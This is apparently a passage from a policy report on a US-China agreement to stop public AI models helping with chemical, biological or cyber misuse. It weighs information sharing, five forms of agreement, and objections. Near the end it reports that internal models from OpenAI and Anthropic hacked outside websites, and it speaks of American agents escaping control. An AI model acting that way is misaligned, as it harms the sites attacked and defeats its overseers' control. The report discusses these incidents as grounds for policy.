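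Applied to a shared baseline, RAND's distinction might lead to these rules:

| Information | Risk of sharing it | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited categories and thresholds | Low | Share |
| Incident alerts | May reveal a weakness in a model or network | Share only what the other side needs to respond |
| Failed tests of the other side's models | May help attackers before a repair | Tell the developer and its government first |
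| Detailed test questions | May teach dangerous skills | Keep national |
| Unpublished training and filtering methods | May improve the rival's models | Keep national |

RAND accepts much of the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these methods themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. This argument has since become stronger in one respect, because UK AISI's estimate of the lag in cyberattacks suggests that a few months could be most of the American lead.

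A lot of safety work is already public. Anthropic has published the design of its filters, and anyone can download HaloGuard or use Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. Officials would give away little by discussing published methods, and could learn which ones the other side's companies use. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

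China has its own reasons for caution. Its officials say that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and American testers who find weak safeguards in a Chinese company's model also learn how far the company has progressed.

American officials would worry that Chinese evaluators might copy the models they tested. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train on American models' answers. China called the accusation groundless. But a safety test needs far fewer answers than copying does. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about 15,000 times as many as a test of 10,000 requests would involve. A limit on the number of requests would let Chinese evaluators check Claude's refusals without collecting enough answers to copy the model.

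## What form an agreement could take, and the case against one

An agreement could be as loose as regular meetings where officials compare methods, or as strict as a treaty limiting which models companies may release. The table shows how one rule, that AI models must not help anyone make a nerve agent, would work under five forms of agreement.

| Form | What the governments would do | Trust it needs | Law it needs |
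|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of practices | Explain to each other how they test models for this kind of help | Little, since each side chooses what to reveal | None |
| Parallel commitments | Each adopt its own rule, whatever the other does | Little | Whatever each country needs at home |
| Joint non-binding guidelines | Publish one text telling developers to make their models refuse | Some, since each side expects the other to try | None for the text itself |
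| Agreed red lines | Define the unacceptable help and what follows if a model gives it | More, since each side must be able to discover violations | Probably a power to stop or withdraw a model |
| Binding limits | Accept a legal duty to keep models that fail an agreed test off the market | The most, with agreed ways of checking | A treaty or similar agreement, and laws to enforce it |

The legal hurdles are higher in the United States. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can sign a lesser agreement alone, but it generally can't impose new duties on American companies unless Congress has passed a law that allows it.

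### The five forms and who wants them

#### Exchange of practices

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces the risks, and neither would owe the other anything in return. They rule out a binding treaty and even shared norms as goals, and would consider red lines only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

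They do leave room for "mutual understandings", such as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted humans to control the decision to use these weapons, so the two sides only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. The two governments could issue a statement on AI and nerve agents in the same way, so this position is closer to supporting joint guidelines than it first appears.

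QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) reproduces a Foreign Affairs essay by the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, who propose slightly more. They want the two countries to agree on a few severe dangers and then develop best practices for testing and safeguards. Officials could discuss how to organize a red team or design a content filter, but not the prompts that make a model misbehave or the biology that makes an answer dangerous.

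Knight and Singer point to gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and scientists around the world objected. Although no treaty required it to, China punished He and tightened its rules, which on paper now largely match those in Europe and North America. However, China had no large industry that depended on editing embryos, whereas stricter AI rules would affect some of its most successful companies.

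#### Parallel commitments

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues for "AI safety in parallel". Each government would test models and add safeguards for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would still meet to exchange warnings and testing methods. Sheehan treats binding agreements as "a bonus" and concedes that the approach may not be enough.

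Sheehan thinks the meetings would be useful even without trust. If Chinese officials say they test for a danger, the Americans can't take their word for it, but a detailed conversation often shows whether they have thought seriously about the problem. Without contact, leaders in each country will assume the other is neglecting safety to win the race.

One country could also try to set a standard for both. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes an American safety certificate for all models, including open Chinese ones. Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face could host foreign open models only if those models were certified. China might then copy the system or rely on it. The United States could do this without an agreement, but Chinese officials might well see it as another framework defined by the United States alone.

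Parallel action stops working in cases like the earlier example of two rival companies, where a company that installs a biology filter loses 12 whether or not its rival has one.

A government that values the protection at more than 12 will therefore require the filter regardless of what the other country does. A government that values it at 5 won't, even though both countries would gain if both required it, since each would then give up only 2 for protection worth 5. In that case, the two governments need a joint rule and a way to notice if either stops enforcing it. A country probably benefits from requiring models to refuse help with nerve agents even if the other country doesn't, but this may not be true of strict cyber filters, which turn away many paying programmers.

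#### Joint non-binding guidelines

MacCarthy and Schonander report that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has suggested official channels, non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents. Chan told China Daily (2026) that the two countries are uniquely positioned to address the risks because they develop the most advanced systems.

The closest Chinese proposal is Xiao's, for voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, along with agreed categories of critical infrastructure to protect. Because these lists would name activities instead of model outputs, they might also restrict the two states' own hackers, which would make them harder to negotiate than a list for public models.

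Zhou Bo, who works at the same Tsinghua University center as Xiao, says in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the two countries have a responsibility to discuss the risks and, if possible, develop common rules.

Neither government could sue the other for ignoring joint guidelines. But both would have accepted the same wording, so anyone who tested their companies' models could say which ones fell short. If the two governments made separate, parallel commitments instead, each could choose wording that its own companies already met.

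#### Agreed red lines

Paul Triolo suggests red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. They would be part of a mechanism for managing crises. A misuse agreement could leave out military escalation and model theft, which are largely about what states do.

Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, has called for mutually acceptable red lines too, but for AI in nuclear command, where Sun considers a total ban unrealistic (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). On misuse, Sun has asked only for contact points, rules on which incidents to report and, in comments to China Daily, regular discussions between officials and experts.

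Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls on the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow AI development. The definition would work like a red line, because meeting it would trigger the slowdown. The paper focuses mainly on losing control of AI, though it also mentions AI helping with weapons.

#### Binding limits

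Chris McGuire proposes constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. His proposal is the closest of these positions to binding limits, although governments could also adopt the constraints as political promises. He wants the United States to tighten export controls at the same time and argues that this would not prevent cooperation on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander report that McGuire would keep export controls out of the safety talks.

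In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former American diplomat Kimmel describes a more ambitious proposal called Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel doubts that China would accept. China may see such a deal as a hidden way to contain it, and it has been reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires. Kimmel writes that China appears to be racing to catch up in nuclear weapons instead of negotiating limits while it is behind.

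### What former negotiators consider feasible

Kimmel asked two groups to score twelve possible topics for the dialogue from 1 to 5, both for importance and for the chance of meaningful progress. One group had seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and the other had six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety.

The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The safety specialists were more optimistic about almost every topic. Nuclear risk, chemical and biological threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors ranked near the top when Kimmel combined importance with feasibility.

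The topics a misuse baseline would cover look like the best place to start, but experienced negotiators still gave them no better than even odds. The poll's thirteen participants came from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, so it shows what some well-placed people think but can't support finer comparisons.

### Chinese conditions

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says cooperation must be reciprocal, stick to high-risk issues and include developing countries, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai's list for mutual exchange includes incident reporting, model evaluation methods and red-teaming, much the same as what Knight and Singer want.

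The disagreement is mostly about who writes the text, since Cai rejects American-defined frameworks and Bessent wants one. Beijing could therefore respond very differently to the same list depending on whether Chinese experts had helped draft it.

Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post setting out two further conditions, according to the Center for American Progress. CCTV said the United States should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition and prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies. It also asked whether American companies should first disclose more and submit to outside audits. Many observers read the post as a signal of the government's position, but it was not an official offer.

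The think tank considers the second condition mostly met, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028. That is generous, because an investigation is not a rule. The federal framework for testing models before release is also secret, so Chinese officials can't check how it treats American companies. The six companies' agreement to hire outside auditors, announced in December, is closer to what CCTV asked for, but it is voluntary.

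### The objections

#### China might sign and not comply

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that China might not be "a trustworthy partner" and that talks could lead to intellectual property theft. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) also questioned whether either country could trust the other to follow AI security norms. Critics can cite the 2015 pledge against commercial hacking. Kimmel adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, since dialogue improves their image and can delay binding rules.

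Outside testing answers much of this objection for public models, but not for versions that only a government can use.

Talks can also collapse for reasons unrelated to compliance. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate. A break like this would end an arrangement that depended on monthly meetings, but rules that each country had already put into its own standards could stay in place.

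#### China might use the talks to win chips or model access

According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Singer wants the United States to reject any exchange of "chips for safety".

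Sheehan argues that the Americans should walk away if China wants only a trade, because making AI safe takes sustained effort and a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. Giving China more chips would also help Chinese companies build more capable models, which would be more useful to attackers than today's if the promised safeguards failed.

Singer, Sheehan, MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire are among the specialists who would keep chips out of the talks, though they disagree about a lot else. MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude the question of Chinese access to models such as Mythos. Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

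#### The United States might give up part of its lead

A rival can learn how to build dangerous abilities from testing methods. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, but officials would rarely have such exact figures when deciding. A list of forbidden outputs avoids most of this problem because a government can agree to it without revealing how its companies comply.

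Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that talks give Washington insight into Chinese AI, including its weaknesses and how to exploit them (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That benefit may reassure Americans, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

#### Guidelines might legitimize censorship

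Chinese officials also apply the word "safety" to political content. If joint guidelines called for developers to prevent "harmful information", Beijing could cite them as American support for blocking criticism of the Communist Party. Kimmel notes that even Xi's phrase "secure and controllable" may refer to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats.

The way to avoid this is to list only chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks, define what help is forbidden under each, and say that the text covers nothing else. Negotiators would have to defend these limits even against additions that may sound harmless. For example, Xiao's suggestions for cooperation include coordinated responses to disinformation, which would bring political speech into the talks.

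#### Safety rules might hide a restraint on competitors

The objection that AI safety could become a pretext for restrictions is mainly a Chinese one. Cai warns against using AI security to justify restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. According to a column that Jewish World Review reprinted in September, China already takes the risks seriously, and the difficulty is persuading officials that AI safety is "not another name for holding China back".

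Giving both countries' models the same test would help, but it might not be enough to prevent suspicion of bias. Chinese models comply with dangerous requests more often under pressure, so more of them than US models would fail at first, even if the test were fair. The two governments could address this suspicion by publishing failures on both sides and giving every developer the same time to fix them.

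#### Trump opposes strong regulation

In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) contrasts American opposition to new rules with China's strict laws on content and data. China could reasonably object to restricting its companies under an agreement that American companies were free to ignore.

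Reuters reported that, before the September talks, the United States suggested asking companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress, which cites the report, considers the idea inadequate.

Self-policing would at least fit the president's views, and the White House Accord already commits six companies to similar steps. Some Republicans would accept more than self-policing. Senator James Lankford told Semafor that the dialogue should set parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement".

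#### Chinese systems might themselves be the threat

CNAS argues that the gravest dangers come from how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI rather than from missing safeguards. It says Chinese systems strengthen the country's armed forces and hackers, help the state censor and spy, and make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The United States could carry out all six of the report's recommendations alone or with allies. One is to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.

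A misuse baseline would not address most of these dangers. It might make one of them worse, because a Chinese model that met a joint standard could look safer to foreign buyers and spread more widely. But CNAS also says that any capable system without adequate safeguards poses some of these risks, and a baseline is meant to reduce those. The assessments CNAS recommends would also help the United States check whether Chinese models met the standard. By June, the Commerce Department had published only three of these assessments, each weeks or months late.

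#### American agents caused some of the worst incidents

Chinese commentators can direct the same argument at American companies. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside websites, and Xiao points out that an open model from Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model more than it fears its own developers.

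These incidents are a good reason to hold talks, but they did not involve misuse, so a misuse list would not have prevented them. The list addresses an American priority, since Bessent has focused on non-state actors. In return, China may want something that addresses its own priority, such as prompt reports when American agents escape control.

The think tank quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who suggests honestly showing China what American researchers observe and what they are doing about it. The think tank proposes starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. The briefing would somewhat embarrass the United States but would not require a concession on chips.

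### What it would take to sign a text

In October, the two governments seemed to be considering an announcement on AI. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) described cooperation on AI as a "potential deliverable" for the Shenzhen summit, meaning something the leaders could announce. By the day of the meeting, the proposals under discussion included joint testing of advanced models and the incident channel, according to a Washington Post report cited in Scott's *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (2026).

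On November 16, three days before the summit, the Trump administration issued a rule to stop China from using advanced American chips in data centers in other countries. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need export licenses for such chips. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. So the Treasury was helping to tighten chip controls while its secretary, Bessent, led the AI talks.

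In September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid this kind of step just before a dialogue. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials expected China might respond and that the administration was divided over chip sales. US officials also said Trump would not raise Nvidia, the chipmaker at the center of a scandal over advanced chips reaching China. But a former head of an American business group in Shanghai predicted that the scandal would "be in the room" anyway (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026).

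The summit went ahead, but the leaders issued no text on AI. The chip rule may have contributed, though Trump's dislike of regulation could explain the outcome equally well. The episode at least shows that the governments can keep talking about AI while they fight over chips, as McGuire predicted. The talks have yet to produce anything as demanding as the constraints McGuire wants.

Knight and Singer want the AI conversation protected from changes in the wider relationship, but it will be hard to separate from trade, because the New York session took place within trade negotiations and the trade truce expires in January. If the two sides fail to extend the truce, the AI dialogue could stop too. If they extend it and want other good news to announce, a short AI text would be one of the easier things to offer.

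The American side would need a text that covered Chinese models, gave away no chips or access to restricted models, and required no new regulation at home. The Chinese side would need to help draft the text, and would need it to apply visibly to American companies and put no special burden on open models. These demands conflict most over open models, and much less over a statement that public models must not help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons.

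To handle the authorship problem, the two governments could publish matching passages in separate documents, as they did in their September statements, this time listing forbidden outputs. Trump could present the list as American best practice, Xi could present it as a consensus between equals, and neither would have to sign the other's document. These would legally be parallel commitments, but their matching wording would make them work much like joint guidelines.
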